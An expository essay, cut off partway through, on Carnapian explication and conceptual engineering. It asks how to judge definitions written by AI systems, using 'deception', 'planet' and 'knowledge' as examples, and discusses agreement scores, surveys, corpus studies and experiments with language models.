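# Success criteria for explication and conceptual engineering as tests of definitions made by AI

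## What explication is and what it means for a definition to succeed

Explication is a method of replacing a vague concept with a more precise one for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced the term in 1945 in his work on probability, and described the method at length in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the explicandum and its precise replacement the explicatum. Scientists and philosophers had used the method long before then. A recent example, largely unproblematic according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, is the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006, after astronomers had found several objects that resembled the nine known planets. It requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have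 cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excludes Pluto but includes the other eight.

Carnap thought that a definition meant to replace an existing concept could be judged only by how well it serves, so he would not have called the new definition of "planet" correct. He proposed four criteria for judging such a replacement: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The same difficulty arises when someone asks an AI system to define "deception" or "agency". Researchers who want to count a chatbot's deceptive answers must first decide what a deceptive answer is. A language model will write them a definition in seconds, but there is no answer key to grade it against.

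### Two steps

Carnap wanted people to make it "at least practically clear" what they mean by the explicandum, the old word, before they look for a replacement. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and begin answering at once when they ask what causality, life, or justice is. Österblom's doctoral thesis on explication quotes passages in which Carnap gives two examples of such clarification. Someone might explain that by "salt" they mean the word's household sense, not the wide class of substances that chemists call salts. Or they might explain that they want an account of "true" as courts and scientists apply it to statements, not as it is used in "true friend" or "true democracy". A few examples of intended and unintended uses like these make the meaning clear enough to start, though the explicandum is still too inexact to define.

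Johann Heinrich Lambert, an eighteenth-century mathematician and philosopher, drew up a fuller checklist in 1771. Its steps were to look for ambiguities in a word, list its synonyms, collect examples, counterexamples and neighbouring concepts, ask what purposes people use the word for, and trace its history.

This step is already useful for "deception", because a person who asks for a definition might be thinking of a seller who winds back a car's odometer, a moth whose wings look like bark, or a straight stick that looks bent in water. A definition that fits the moth will probably seem badly wrong to someone who had the seller in mind. That person and whoever wrote the definition could argue for a long time without disagreeing about anything, because they mean different things by the word.

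The next step is to state rules for using the new concept, the explicatum, ideally as a definition, in terms that belong to the theory where it will be used. For household salt, the explicatum is sodium chloride. For "true", Carnap pointed to the logician Alfred Tarski's definition for formal languages. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the clarification stays in informal terms and only the explicatum uses those of the target theory. The explicatum doesn't have to replace the old concept everywhere. For example, fishmongers can go on using the old concept of fish even though biologists have their own.

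### The four criteria

The first criterion on Carnap's list is similarity. People should be able to use the explicatum in most of the cases where they have so far used the explicandum, but he allowed considerable differences between the two. His main example is fish. As Carnap describes it, the everyday concept covers any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a concept he labels *piscis*, which excludes whales and seals because it covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life.

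Carnap imagines a rival to *piscis* that is also exactly defined but still includes whales and seals, and so is much closer to ordinary usage. He thought nobody had considered it because animals that live in the same place have little else in common, whereas biologists can make many general statements about *piscis*. Österblom doubts that the rival could be anywhere near as exact, since plenty of animals spend only part of their lives in water. That objection seems fair but easy to answer, because a zoologist could set a threshold, say half the animal's life. The definition would then be exact, but biologists could still make few general statements with it, which was Carnap's point.

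He makes a similar point about warmth. The everyday comparison "warmer" rests on how things feel to the skin, and temperature replaces it. Write W(x, y) for "x feels warmer than y" and T(x) for the temperature of x. Similarity then demands only this:

In most cases, if W(x, y), then T(x) > T(y).

Carnap considers a person who enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer gives the same reading. People conclude that they were mistaken rather than reject the concept of temperature, and Carnap observes that the meaning of "warmer" has by now changed to fit the thermometer. He also rejects a stricter requirement, that x may have a higher temperature than y only if x feels warmer than y. People can't feel a difference of a tenth of a degree, so the readings of any decent thermometer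 would often violate this requirement.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Carnap ranks three kinds of concept. Classificatory concepts such as "warm" sort things into kinds, comparative concepts such as "warmer" order them, and quantitative concepts such as temperature assign them numbers. He thought that science tends to move towards quantitative concepts, but he did not require an explication to produce one. For example, *Piscis* is a classificatory concept, just as fish is.

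The next criterion, exactness, requires exactly stated rules for using the explicatum, so that the concept joins "a well-connected system of scientific concepts". Carnap was content with a system as elementary as the number words of everyday language, and he recommended formal languages to philosophers only in special cases. Brun and Österblom both point this out to correct the many readers who took exactness as a demand for symbolic logic. For comparing the precision of two expressions, Carnap liked a proposal by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Roughly, U is more precise than T if U has at least one admissible interpretation, every admissible interpretation of U is also one of T, and T has others.

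A concept is fruitful, in Carnap's sense, if people can use it to formulate many universal statements. These are empirical laws for a concept like temperature and theorems for a logical concept. Temperature is very fruitful because it occurs in many important laws. A concept can be exact without being fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws connecting it with other quantities, and gave it up when they found none. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Carnap never explained how to count the universal statements, and trivial changes of wording can turn one law into endlessly many.

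Simplicity is the least important of Carnap's four criteria. The explicatum should be as simple as the other three allow, and Carnap suggested judging this by the form of the definition and the form of the laws that connect the concept with others. He ranked simplicity last because scientists have introduced many complicated concepts that turned out to be very useful. Simplicity therefore only decides between candidates that do about equally well on the other criteria. For example, brevity doesn't count in favor of a one-line definition of "agency" if a longer one supports more laws.

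It is much less clear how to weigh the other three criteria against each other. In a 1963 reply to critics, Carnap wrote that "the only essential requirement is that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum". But Brun argues that *piscis*, the explicatum in Carnap's own favourite example, would be a good one even if it were exactly as vague as *fish*, because its merit is its fruitfulness. Some philosophers, including James Justus and Joshua Shepherd, go further and treat fruitfulness as the aim and precision mostly as a means to it. Österblom rejects the idea that precision matters only as a means, both as a reading of Carnap and as advice about explication.

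The AI researcher Pei Wang, who follows the four requirements in his own work, describes the same conflict in *Working Definition*, a page of his online book on intelligence. An exact and simple definition of an ordinary word tends to be less similar to the word's everyday use, while a definition that stays close to that use leaves a theory too uncertain to be fruitful. He advises against stressing any one requirement too much. That is sensible, but two people who weight the requirements differently could both follow this advice and still choose different definitions.

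### Satisfactory or unsatisfactory

In an ordinary problem, such as finding the product of 3 and 5, the question and the answer are both exact. In a problem of explication, people want an exact answer even though the question contains the very concept that is too vague. Carnap called this one of the "puzzling peculiarities" of explication and concluded that asking whether a proposed explicatum is right or wrong "makes no good sense because there is no clear-cut answer". He thought people should ask instead whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another one. Several explicata of the same concept may be satisfactory. Brun gives the example of the number two, which the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann identified with different sets. Carnap also wanted two explicata for probability, but that was because he found two vague concepts behind the one word.

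Whether a definition is satisfactory depends on its purpose. The botanical concept of berry excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. Brun uses it to show how a definition that suits one purpose can be inadequate for another, since the botanical one does not even roughly match what people mean by "berry" in a kitchen.

Peter Strawson objected to explication in 1963, arguing that to give rules for an exact scientific concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on his methodology, that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language. In his view, a problem that disappears once someone states it precisely was never genuine.

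Brun partly agrees with Strawson. Someone who wants to understand the everyday concept for its own sake has little direct use for a replacement, though explication may uncover ambiguities in it. In other cases, Brun thinks, Strawson's objection amounts to saying that the explicatum is not similar enough to the everyday concept for its purpose. Even read this way, the objection is stronger for deception than for fish. Someone who hears that a chatbot has passed a deception test wants to know whether it will mislead them in the ordinary sense. If the test uses a technical definition that leaves out half of the ordinary cases, its designers have changed the subject.

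### Analysis and engineering

Strawson's alternative was a form of conceptual analysis, which states the conditions under which an existing concept applies and does not aim to change it. If speakers call whales fish and a philosopher's analysis of their concept excludes whales, then whales are a counterexample and the analysis fails. An explication that excludes whales also departs from usage, but the gain in fruitfulness may outweigh that drawback. So the evidence needed to judge a definition such as "deception is causing a false belief on purpose" depends on whether its author meant it as an analysis or an explication.

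Conceptual engineering is broader than explication. It means assessing concepts and revising or replacing them to serve some purpose better, and the purpose need not be scientific. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks what purposes people want the concepts of gender and race to serve, and looks for definitions that would be effective tools against injustice. Cappelen (2018) uses the term for assessing and improving "our representational devices", a phrase broad enough to cover words as well as concepts. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, and argues that it should include building new concepts as well as repairing old ones.

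People who write about AI already have to choose between analysing a concept and engineering one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) engineers its definition of "AI assistant" because the term was new, people applied it loosely to a range of technologies, and there might be no single concept behind it to analyse. The definition was meant to pick out a class of systems that raise similar ethical and social questions. The paper defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, across one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. The word "function" is deliberate. Under this definition, an assistant that malfunctions and sends the wrong email is still an assistant, whereas a definition based on what the system can do might have excluded it. The paper could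 defend this choice by pointing to its use in discussions of safety, without having to show that English speakers already talk that way.

### Checkable partial standards

An AI system can quickly produce twenty definitions like that one, each with a list of reasons, but checking them is harder. A program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and an engineer can run tests on code. There is no such procedure for checking a definition of "agency", and if Carnap was right, there is no single correct answer to find.

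Asking experts does not solve this problem, because experts disagree, and their disagreement is often why someone wanted a definition. For example, some hold that an agent must have beliefs and desires, while others require only goal-directed behaviour. Each group will tend to give a lower rating to a definition that fits the other group's view. Using a second AI system to grade the first raises the same problem, since somebody has to decide what it should reward.

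People who disagree about the right definition can still look for a checkable partial standard, which is a test that gives them all the same result and rules out some candidate definitions without determining which one is right.

Set theory has a very clean example. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, such as the coordinates of a point on a map, where (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different things. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, who treated the ordered pair as a model of explication in 1960, noted that any definition of it has to satisfy one condition:

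If (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

Suppose someone defines (x, y) as the set {x, y}. Sets have no order, so {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set, and the condition that equal pairs have the same first and second members would require that 1 = 2. The definition fails, and everyone can see this whatever they believe an ordered pair really is. The Polish mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as {{x}, {x, y}}. Here x is the only thing that belongs to every member of the outer set, so two equal pairs must have the same x. The members together contain only x and y, so the pairs must also have the same y, and the definition passes. Norbert Wiener's earlier definition, {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}, also passes but gives a different set, so the condition doesn't determine which of the two to choose.

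Something similar is possible outside mathematics. Brun separates out two requirements that, unlike Carnap's official four, do not come in degrees. The rules for an explicatum must be unambiguous, and they must not lead to contradictions. Suppose an AI system defines deception as an act that always involves intent, then lists unintentional deception as one kind. Someone who thinks intent is essential to deception and someone who thinks it is irrelevant will both reject that definition.

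Passing such a test is weak evidence of quality. "Deception is any sentence of exactly seven words" is consistent and unambiguous, but useless. To reject it, people need a criterion like similarity or fruitfulness. Carnap stated those as matters of degree, so somebody has to decide how many cases make "most" and which general statements count. Definitions of the ordered pair were easy to judge because mathematicians already agreed on what they needed it for. People defining deception would first have to agree on the conditions a definition must meet, and a lawyer who sues over misleading advertisements may want different conditions from an engineer who trains chatbots.

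## Similarity: checking a definition against how people use the word

A researcher can turn Carnap's similarity criterion into a test by collecting cases, recording whether speakers apply the word to each one, and calculating how often the definition classifies them the same way speakers do. The result depends heavily on which cases the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets.

### An agreement score

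Number the cases from 1 to n. Let aᵢ be 1 if the definition classifies case i as most speakers do, and 0 if it doesn't. Let wᵢ be the weight of case i, a number that expresses how much the case matters. The agreement score is the weighted share of cases on which the definition matches the speakers:

S = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose an AI system has written two definitions of deception. According to the lie definition, deception is stating something one believes to be false in order to make someone believe it. According to the effect definition, deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. The table shows the result of applying each definition to ten cases, alongside hypothetical verdicts from speakers.

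| Case | Speakers | Lie definition | Effect definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller denies that a car has crashed, knowing that it has, and the buyer believes it | yes | yes | yes |
| An applicant invents a degree and the employer believes it | yes | yes | yes |
| A seller secretly winds back the odometer and fools the buyer | yes | no | yes |
| A seller picks only true facts, so that the buyer will think the car has never crashed | yes | no | yes |
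| A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand and the others fold | yes | no | yes |
| A clerk misreads the timetable and sends a traveller to the wrong platform | no | no | yes |
| A teacher repeats an error from a textbook and the class believes it | no | no | yes |
| An actor says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark | no | no | no |
| A stranger gives correct directions | no | no | no |
| A shopkeeper admits that the milk is old | no | no | no |

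If every case has the same weight, the lie definition scores 0.7 because it misses three tricks that involve no false statement, and the effect definition scores 0.8 because it wrongly includes two honest mistakes.

Suppose engineers want the definition for sorting a chatbot's answers, where honest mistakes are much more common than clever tricks. They give each of the two honest mistakes a weight of 3 and leave the other weights at 1, for a total of 14. The lie definition now scores 11/14, or 0.79, and the effect definition 8/14, or 0.57, so their order has reversed. Any weight above 1.5 for each honest mistake would reverse it. Adding two more honest mistakes and keeping all the weights equal would also put the lie definition ahead, by 9/12 to 8/12.

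Carnap's phrase "in most cases" suggests weighting cases by how often people use the word in them. But Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, takes the requirement to concern most of the important cases, which can differ from the most frequent ones. When people talk about fish, they probably mention cod more often than whales, but whales would matter a great deal to someone drafting a law on fishing.

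Speakers also disagree. One way to allow for this is to let aᵢ be the share of speakers who agree with the definition about case i. If 60% call the poker player's bluff deception, a definition that includes it gets 0.6 for that case and one that excludes it gets 0.4. No definition can then score 1, so it makes sense to compare each score with the highest one possible. The score also depends on the mix of cases in the list. If only 5 cases in 100 are deception, a useless definition under which nothing is ever deception scores 0.95.

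People who disagree about deception could agree on the cases and weights before they see any definitions. That would at least stop them from picking cases to suit the definition they favour.

### Similarity as geometry

The agreement score counts matches but ignores how the cases relate. In *Explicating ‘Explication’ via Conceptual Spaces*, De Benedetto (2020) takes a more ambitious approach and restates Carnap's criteria as geometrical conditions. He uses a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in which each quality, such as hue or weight, is a dimension of a space. Things that people judge more alike lie closer together. A concept is one or more regions of the space, and a vague concept has a border zone around its clear cases.

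Exactness could then mean that the explicatum has a smaller border zone than the explicandum, and simplicity could mean that its region can be drawn with few corners. Fruitfulness in Carnap's sense depends on the surrounding theory, which the space doesn't represent. De Benedetto suggests conditions on shape as a substitute, such as convexity, which requires that anything lying between two members of a concept is also a member.

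Brun develops several competing readings of similarity. Hanna's, from 1967, is very strict. It requires clear cases to stay in and clear non-cases to stay out, so only borderline cases may change. Carnap's *piscis* fails this test because it excludes whales, which were clear cases of the old concept of fish. Quine's reading protects clear cases only in favoured contexts. Brun's own reading lets people first adjust the extension of the old concept, then requires that each of its members can be paired with a different member of the explicatum. Brun admits that almost any replacement passes this test, though he thinks it is more informative when applied to whole systems of concepts.

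De Benedetto adds a reading of his own, in which single cases may move quite freely as long as the large-scale layout survives. Let d₁ be distance in the old space, d₂ distance in the new one, and f the function that carries each case across. For some constants A ≥ 1 and B ≥ 0, every pair of cases must satisfy

d₁(x, y)/A − B ≤ d₂(f(x), f(y)) ≤ A·d₁(x, y) + B

For example, if A = 2 and B = 1, two cases that were 10 units apart in the old space must be between 4 and 21 units apart in the new one. Every point in the new space must also lie within some distance C of a case carried over from the old one. De Benedetto requires that A + B be no larger than the diameter of the larger space, and C no larger than the diameter of the new one.

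These limits are too loose. Suppose both spaces are 10 units across and f sends every case to the same point. All the new distances are 0, so the original layout is lost, but every condition still holds with A = 2, B = 8 and C = 10. De Benedetto offers this reading only as an example and mentions stricter ones, such as keeping the distances between typical cases exactly the same. He doesn't endorse any reading as correct, so anyone who adopts his framework has to choose one. They also need a space to begin with. He doubts that very abstract concepts such as truth have one, and the same problem might arise for "agency".

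### Asking speakers

In a 1955 essay, Carnap proposed collecting verdicts by presenting speakers with possible cases and asking whether a word applies to them. Experimental philosophers now do much the same with surveys. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, argue that this work belongs in the first step of explication, where people clarify the explicandum. Surveys can find borderline cases, such as a part-human, part-robot system that may or may not feel pain. They can also show that one word covers several concepts, or that something irrelevant is influencing the answers.

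In a well-known study of the word "intentionally", the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that most people say an agent brought about a bad side effect intentionally, but a good one unintentionally. Later researchers found that question order and respondents' personalities affect these answers, and that a sizeable minority judges both cases the same way. Such variation is a problem for the agreement score. If half of speakers think deception requires intent and the other half don't, their average verdict may not match anyone's concept. A separate score for each group would be more informative.

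Critics of experimental philosophy have doubted that such data matter. Frank Jackson argues that polls can help to show which concepts people have, but not which ones they should have. A test of similarity concerns only the concepts people have, so this is no objection to using polls for it. Antti Kauppinen raises a more serious objection. He thinks surveys capture surface reactions, while philosophers need the judgements competent speakers make in good conditions, which only dialogue can bring out. For a word like "deception", though, surface reactions are a large part of what we want to know, since people who use a chatbot will judge it without a philosopher's help.

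Shepherd and Justus don't want people to take a definition straight from surveys. They point to research on "innate", which found that people conflate three features of a trait: being fixed, being typical of the species, and having a purpose. Traits often have only some of these, so a definition that included all three would probably be of little use to biologists. A survey can show what the ordinary concept contains, but people have to decide what to keep based on their theoretical aims.

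In *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, Pinder (2017) has doubts about this proposal and suggests that experimental philosophy can directly help to construct fruitful concepts. The two uses need different surveys. To measure similarity, researchers would ask people whether a misleading but true answer is deception. To build a fruitful concept, they may find it more useful to test whether misleading answers and outright lies affect people's trust differently, whatever people call them.

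One experiment did compare rival definitions with people's judgements, and it used numbers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for explanatory power, the degree to which a hypothesis h explains some data d. A simple one is Pr(d|h) − Pr(d), the amount by which h raises the probability of the data. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed another:

E(d, h) = [Pr(h|d) − Pr(h|not-d)] / [Pr(h|d) + Pr(h|not-d)]

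In *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach (2010) tested six such formulas on 26 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student saw two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. A coin flip decided which urn to use, but the student didn't learn the result. The experimenter then drew ten balls, one at a time without replacement. After each draw, the student marked on a line how well "urn A was chosen" explained the draws so far, and did the same for urn B. The line ran from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", and Schupbach converted the marks to a scale from −1 to 1. This gave 20 judgements per student, or 520 in total. The students also estimated the relevant probabilities, so that he could calculate each formula both from their estimates and from the true values.

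Suppose the first ball is black. The probability of drawing a black ball was 0.75 if the urn is A and 0.375 if it is B, so 0.5625 overall. The simple formula gives urn A an explanatory power of 0.75 − 0.5625, or about 0.19. The probability of urn A is 2/3 after a black ball and would have been 2/7 after a white one, so E gives 0.4. A student who marked 0.4 would match E exactly.

Schupbach measured the distance between the judgements and each formula's values by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. He rejected correlation, the more usual choice, because two sets of numbers can be perfectly correlated and still far apart. For example, the readings of a thermometer that is always five degrees too high correlate perfectly with the true temperatures. E came closest to the students' judgements on average, and its average error was also the nearest to zero. Schupbach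 took this as clear but not conclusive evidence that E is similar to the ordinary concept.

That seems about right. He had helped to devise the winning formula, but he compared it with its rivals on the same data. The larger worry is that only 26 students took part, and they judged a single kind of case. A later experiment on explanatory judgements by Colombo, Postma-Nilsenová and Sprenger had 671 participants. Other experiments have found that people's judgements of explanatory power depend strongly on how credible they already find the hypothesis. This effect could hardly show up in the urn experiment, because the coin made both urns equally likely at the start.

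### Counting recorded uses

In a survey, people judge cases that a researcher has chosen, whereas a corpus (a large collection of recorded language) shows how people use the word without being asked about it. Researchers can count uses in a corpus to find how often each kind of case comes up, then use those frequencies as weights in the agreement score.

In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2025), Haket and Daniels studied 24 words, many of them common targets of conceptual engineering, including "planet", "truth", "duty" and "family". They took their data from the spoken part of the British National Corpus 2014, which contains 1,251 unscripted conversations among 672 volunteers. They used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to turn every occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Planet" in a chat about astronomy should get different numbers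 from "planet" in "what planet are you on?" They then reduced these numbers to their main directions of variation and sorted the occurrences into groups of similar uses. They repeated the sorting 1,000 times from random starting points to check whether the same groups came back.

Haket and Daniels also varied how much context BERT received. The groups were least distinct when it received four tokens (words or pieces of words) on each side of the target, and most distinct at about forty. The average utterance in the corpus is about ten tokens long, so a single utterance is often too short to show how the speaker is using a word. Someone who collects cases of "deception" should therefore record the surrounding conversation too. Haket and Daniels conclude that even seemingly straightforward words have complex patterns of use that are hard to capture in a simple definition.

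Their method was bound to find some complexity, however. They chose the number of groups with a score for how well separated the groups are, and that score is defined only for two or more groups, so even a word with one uniform use would be divided. Grouping similar uses also doesn't show whether people would apply the word to a particular case. Someone may say "planet" nine times in a conversation without revealing whether they would apply it to Pluto, and people rarely mention all the things they would refuse to call planets. The conversations are also unlikely to cover new cases, such as whether a chatbot had deceived someone, because volunteers recorded them between 2012 and 2014. Researchers have to ask people about such cases, as some surveys on lying by machines have done.

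### Verdicts from a language model

A language model can classify cases much faster than a panel of speakers. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". The definitions of "planet" were the Oxford English Dictionary's, a draft by the International Astronomical Union, and the one the Union adopted eight days later. The definitions of "woman" came from the same dictionary, Haslanger, and Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. Haslanger defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction.

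For each concept, Allen drew 100 entries from Wikidata, a collaborative database. According to Wikidata, half were examples of the concept and half were not. GPT-4 received a definition, the name of an entry and a summary from Wikipedia. It wrote an argument about whether the entry fitted the definition, then answered "positive" or "negative".

GPT-4's answers matched Wikidata on 96 to 98 entries out of 100, depending on the definition. Allen also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. With 98 matches and 50 expected by chance, kappa is (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96. The adopted definition of "planet" and the Homosaurus definition of "woman" both reached this value, and the lowest was 0.92. Allen attributed 12 of the 18 mismatches to Wikidata. For example,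 Wikidata listed an object as a planet, but Wikipedia describes it as a brown dwarf, and GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions.

These scores are too high for a model that applied the definitions as written. The adopted definition of "planet" requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight planets do. At least 42 of the 50 planets from Wikidata therefore fail the definition, but GPT-4 accepted 49. If it had applied the definition literally, it could have matched Wikidata on at most 58 of 100 entries. It must have read "the Sun" as "a star" or used the ordinary meaning of "planet". Something similar probably happened with Haslanger's definition. Short biographies seldom mention subordination, but GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 women. One of the two it rejected was a former governor of an Austrian state. Its stated reason was that the description gave too little information about her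 bodily features and subordination, which Allen counted as the model's mistake.

So the experiment doesn't show that the adopted definition of "planet" is similar to ordinary use. A repeat of the experiment could use an invented word instead of "planet", which would make the model rely almost entirely on the definition.

If GPT-4 was following ordinary usage, its verdicts may be evidence of that usage. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, argue that language models' output can reveal how people use concepts, and the biases in that use, because the models learn from text people wrote. They also warn that this text may not represent how people speak, and that models can exaggerate patterns in their training data. In one set of images, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and this disparity rose to 68% in the output of a model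 trained on the images.

A model's verdicts are therefore indirect evidence of usage, and weaker than a decent survey. They are weaker still when the same model wrote the definition, since they may well repeat the assumptions behind it. But they are cheap to collect. A researcher could run a thousand cases past several models, then ask people about the cases where the models' verdicts differ. It would be wise to include some cases where the verdicts match, in case the models all share the same error.

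### Changing the subject

A definition can match how people use a word in most cases and still fail to answer the original question. Strawson compared explication to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

His argument is easier to follow with the example of warmth. A plate feels warm to one person and cold to another. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to call either person wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. Each step looks fine, but the conclusion is hard to accept. If people talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that someone's impression is mistaken. But they still haven't learned what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth. In the same way, the effect definition makes it trivially true that a chatbot without intentions can deceive.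 Someone who was puzzled about whether deception needs an intention would learn nothing from this.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for others. He argued that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who slices a sample with a microtome, a special cutting instrument, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher defends explication but thinks this comparison fails, because Strawson's philosopher has a problem about the ordinary concept, while the bacteriologist never had one about pocketknives.

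Maher has a better reply, which is that people who want to know whether an ordinary sentence is true can restate it with precise concepts and try to prove or disprove the new version. The restatement often shows that the original was ambiguous. If the precise concepts have matched the ordinary ones well in other cases, people have reason to expect that the original sentence has the same answer. They can also translate the proof back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces them. Maher applied this method to the claim that finding something that is both F and G always confirms the law "all F are G". He first had to add "given no background evidence", then proved the precise version false and concluded that the ordinary version is false too.

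The agreement score is useful because a high score lets people apply a result about the explicatum to the explicandum. That inference is only as reliable as the list of cases used for the score, so a definition that scored well on used-car sellers may not be a good guide to chatbots.

Pinder points out that Maher compares the old and new concepts, so his argument needs both. He therefore distinguishes partial explication, which introduces a new concept beside the old one, from full explication, which also stops using the old one in the relevant theory. Strawson's charge is strongest against full explication, and even then only if the original puzzle can no longer arise with the new concept. Pinder also notes that not every philosophical problem is a puzzle about an ordinary concept. Astronomers wanted a principled way to sort the objects in the solar system, so they didn't change the subject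 when they redefined "planet". I think this rightly limits Strawson's objection to cases where people asked about the old concept.

As Justus notes, Carnap never said how similar a definition must be to ordinary usage. No single threshold would work, because the similarity needed depends on what people will take the results to mean. Suppose a company uses the lie definition and announces that 1% of its chatbot's answers are deceptive. If another 4% are true but deliberately misleading, and most readers would call those deceptive too, then the rate as they understand it is 5%. If the engineers have good reasons to count lies separately, they could keep their definition and call the result a rate of lying.

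## Counterexamples, repairs and simplicity

A definition that classifies 99 of 100 cases correctly has an agreement score of 0.99. Many philosophers would still reject it, because they treat a single clear counterexample, a case the definition wrongly includes or excludes, as a refutation.

The best-known counterexamples come from the philosopher Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, which attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In his first case, the president of a company has told Smith that Jones will get a certain job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, and most people would say that he doesn't know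 it.

### What a counterexample proves

In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri sets out the argument in three steps. If knowledge is justified true belief, then the person in Gettier's case knows. That person doesn't know. So knowledge is not justified true belief. Someone who offers the definition as a conceptual analysis has to reject one of the premises or give up the definition, however many other cases it fits.

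A counterexample to an explication is only a drawback, which other gains may outweigh. Olsson (2012), in *Reliabilism as Explicating Knowledge*, uses this point to defend reliabilism, which says that people know something if it is true, they believe it, and they acquired the belief through a reliable process. Carnap required an explication to agree with the original concept only in most cases. A Gettier case needs two unlikely events, since a well-supported belief has to be false and luck then has to make a conclusion drawn from it true. Olsson concludes that such cases are too rare to refute reliabilism as an explication. He calls them "the whales of epistemology" because they resemble knowledge in some respects and ignorance in others, and he points out that zoologists didn't classify whales by consulting their intuitions.

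The rarity of a counterexample is a weak defence of a definition on its own, though, because rare cases can be important. In 1990, a definition of deception that excluded everything machines do would have fit almost every recorded use of the word, but it would be useless now to anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot deceives people.

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that a counterexample need not refute even an analysis. He observes that moral philosophers already think this way. Utilitarianism seems to permit punishing an innocent person in some rare situations, and its defenders usually admit that this looks wrong but keep the theory. Weatherson would judge a theory of knowledge by how well it fits people's verdicts, whether its consequences are acceptable, whether the concept it describes matters to other theories, and how simple it is. He thinks justified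 true belief does badly on the first criterion but may beat its rivals on the other three. If so, "know" might mean justified true belief, and people would be wrong about Smith.

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) is not convinced that the verdict about Smith comes from a faulty mental shortcut. He says that anyone who makes this claim should identify the shortcut and show independently that people use it, and he knows of no promising attempt. He also rejects the definition for other reasons. For example, people readily say that an animal or a small child knows where something is, but it seems out of place to ask whether the animal's belief is justified.

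But Williamson agrees that philosophers should not discard a theory because of one verdict. Their method is error-fragile, meaning that a single mistake can do lasting damage. Suppose a definition is tested against 50 cases, and people's verdict on each has a 98% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 verdicts are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A definition that matches every verdict therefore probably matches at least one mistaken verdict.

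Verdicts on Gettier cases seem less reliable than most. Weinberg reviews the experiments in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*. Most people deny knowledge in these cases. Weinberg and two colleagues found early on that this varies between cultures, a result Olsson cites, but it failed to replicate. The verdicts do, however, shift with details that shouldn't matter. When a thief swaps someone's pen for a nearly identical one, people are fairly willing to say that the owner still knows there is a pen there, but they are much less willing when the substitute is very different. In another experiment, participants read a story in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty and was right by luck. Nearly half of them later remembered the word as "knew". Weinberg concludes only that philosophers should keep open the possibility that knowledge is justified true belief, which is fair, though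 the evidence still mostly goes against that definition.

### The counterexample game

When philosophers find a counterexample to a definition, they usually repair the definition and look for another counterexample. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same.

They chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One model then described a concrete, realistic case that the definition would misclassify. Another model, or another copy of the same one, revised the definition to handle that case, and the cycle repeated. The instructions forbade the reviser to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

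In the longer version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random for 50 rounds. Drucker and Mahowald ran 120 such chains, or 6,000 cycles of attack and repair. In a shorter version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, for another 1,200 cycles. The models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs in half of the chains and only the current definition in the other half, but the results were almost the same.

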